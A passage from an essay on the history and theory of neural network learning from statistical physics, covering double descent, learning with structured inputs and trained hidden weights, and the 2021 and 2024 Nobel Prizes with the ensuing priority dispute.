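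The model's inputs can also be criticized, because photographs and sentences have strong structure. Hastie and colleagues do not expect their results to hold when the data have few dimensions. It is also unclear how often practical networks come near the peak in test error. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters. Many networks for that task were smaller, so the older picture of a single descent would apply to them.

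Some later work has put structure into the inputs. In the hidden manifold model of Sebastian Goldt and colleagues, a few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the labels, and the error depends mainly on the number of these variables. Bruno Loureiro and colleagues replaced random features with those of trained deep networks and found that theory with Gaussian inputs could still predict learning curves on some real data sets. This is good evidence that assuming Gaussian inputs is less restrictive than it looks, but the theory takes the useful features as given and does not explain where they come from.

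To answer that objection, theorists had to study networks that learn their hidden weights and have about as many hidden units as inputs. With $N$ inputs, the number of weights is proportional to $N^2$, and so is the relevant number of examples. Hugo Cui, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová found in 2023 that when the number of examples is only proportional to $N$, even the Bayes-optimal student of such a network does no better than linear regression.

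Antoine Maillard and colleagues solved the case of $N^2$ examples in 2024 for hidden units that square the weighted sum of their inputs. The network's output depends on the inputs only through a symmetric matrix with about $N^2/2$ different entries. Without noise, each example gives one linear equation for these entries, so that many examples are always enough. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, that is about half a million examples for a million weights. Maillard's group also found a version of approximate message passing that reaches the optimal error.

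In 2025 Jean Barbier, Mauro Pastore and colleagues extended the theory to general hidden units. With few examples, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. With more, its hidden units begin to align with individual hidden units of the teacher, starting with those that contribute most to the output. The same specialisation occurs in small committee machines, but here the network can have any ratio of hidden units to inputs. Practical training algorithms may fail to find the specialised state, much as fast algorithms fail to find the teacher of a binary perceptron. Later that year the same group studied networks with several hidden layers.

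These calculations address the complaint about fixed features, at least in principle. But they still assume random inputs and a teacher with the same architecture as the student, and parts of them rely on replica methods and have not been fully proved. No one has yet combined learned features with realistic data in a theory as complete as the one for the perceptron.

### Two Nobel Prizes

Giorgio Parisi shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disorder and fluctuations, including his solution of the spin glass. In 2024 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the prize for discoveries that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Both prizes changed how people tell the history of the perceptron calculations, though neither was awarded for them.

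Interest in the old results revived with the success of deep learning, before Parisi's Nobel Prize in 2021. Martin and Mahoney called for a return to the statistical mechanics of neural networks in 2017, and the dispute over double descent and Barbier's proof also came before the prize. The 2021 and 2024 prizes mainly brought the history to a wider public and simplified how it was told. After 2021, it became natural to link the older work to Parisi's prize, as the Higgs Centre did with Gardner's. After 2024, popular accounts could describe physics as the birthplace of artificial intelligence.

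That description fits Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton helped invent and which takes its name and mathematics from statistical physics. It fits today's large networks less well because they learn by back-propagation, which did not come from spin-glass theory.

The second prize also revived the quarrel over priority that Olazaran had recorded in the 1980s. In December 2024 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that the committee had passed over earlier inventors, among them Shun'ichi Amari, who in 1972 had published a learning network much like Hopfield's. Specialists often share the credit more widely. Xu and colleagues, for example, introduce associative memory by citing 1972 work by Kaoru Nakano, Amari and Teuvo Kohonen before citing Hopfield.
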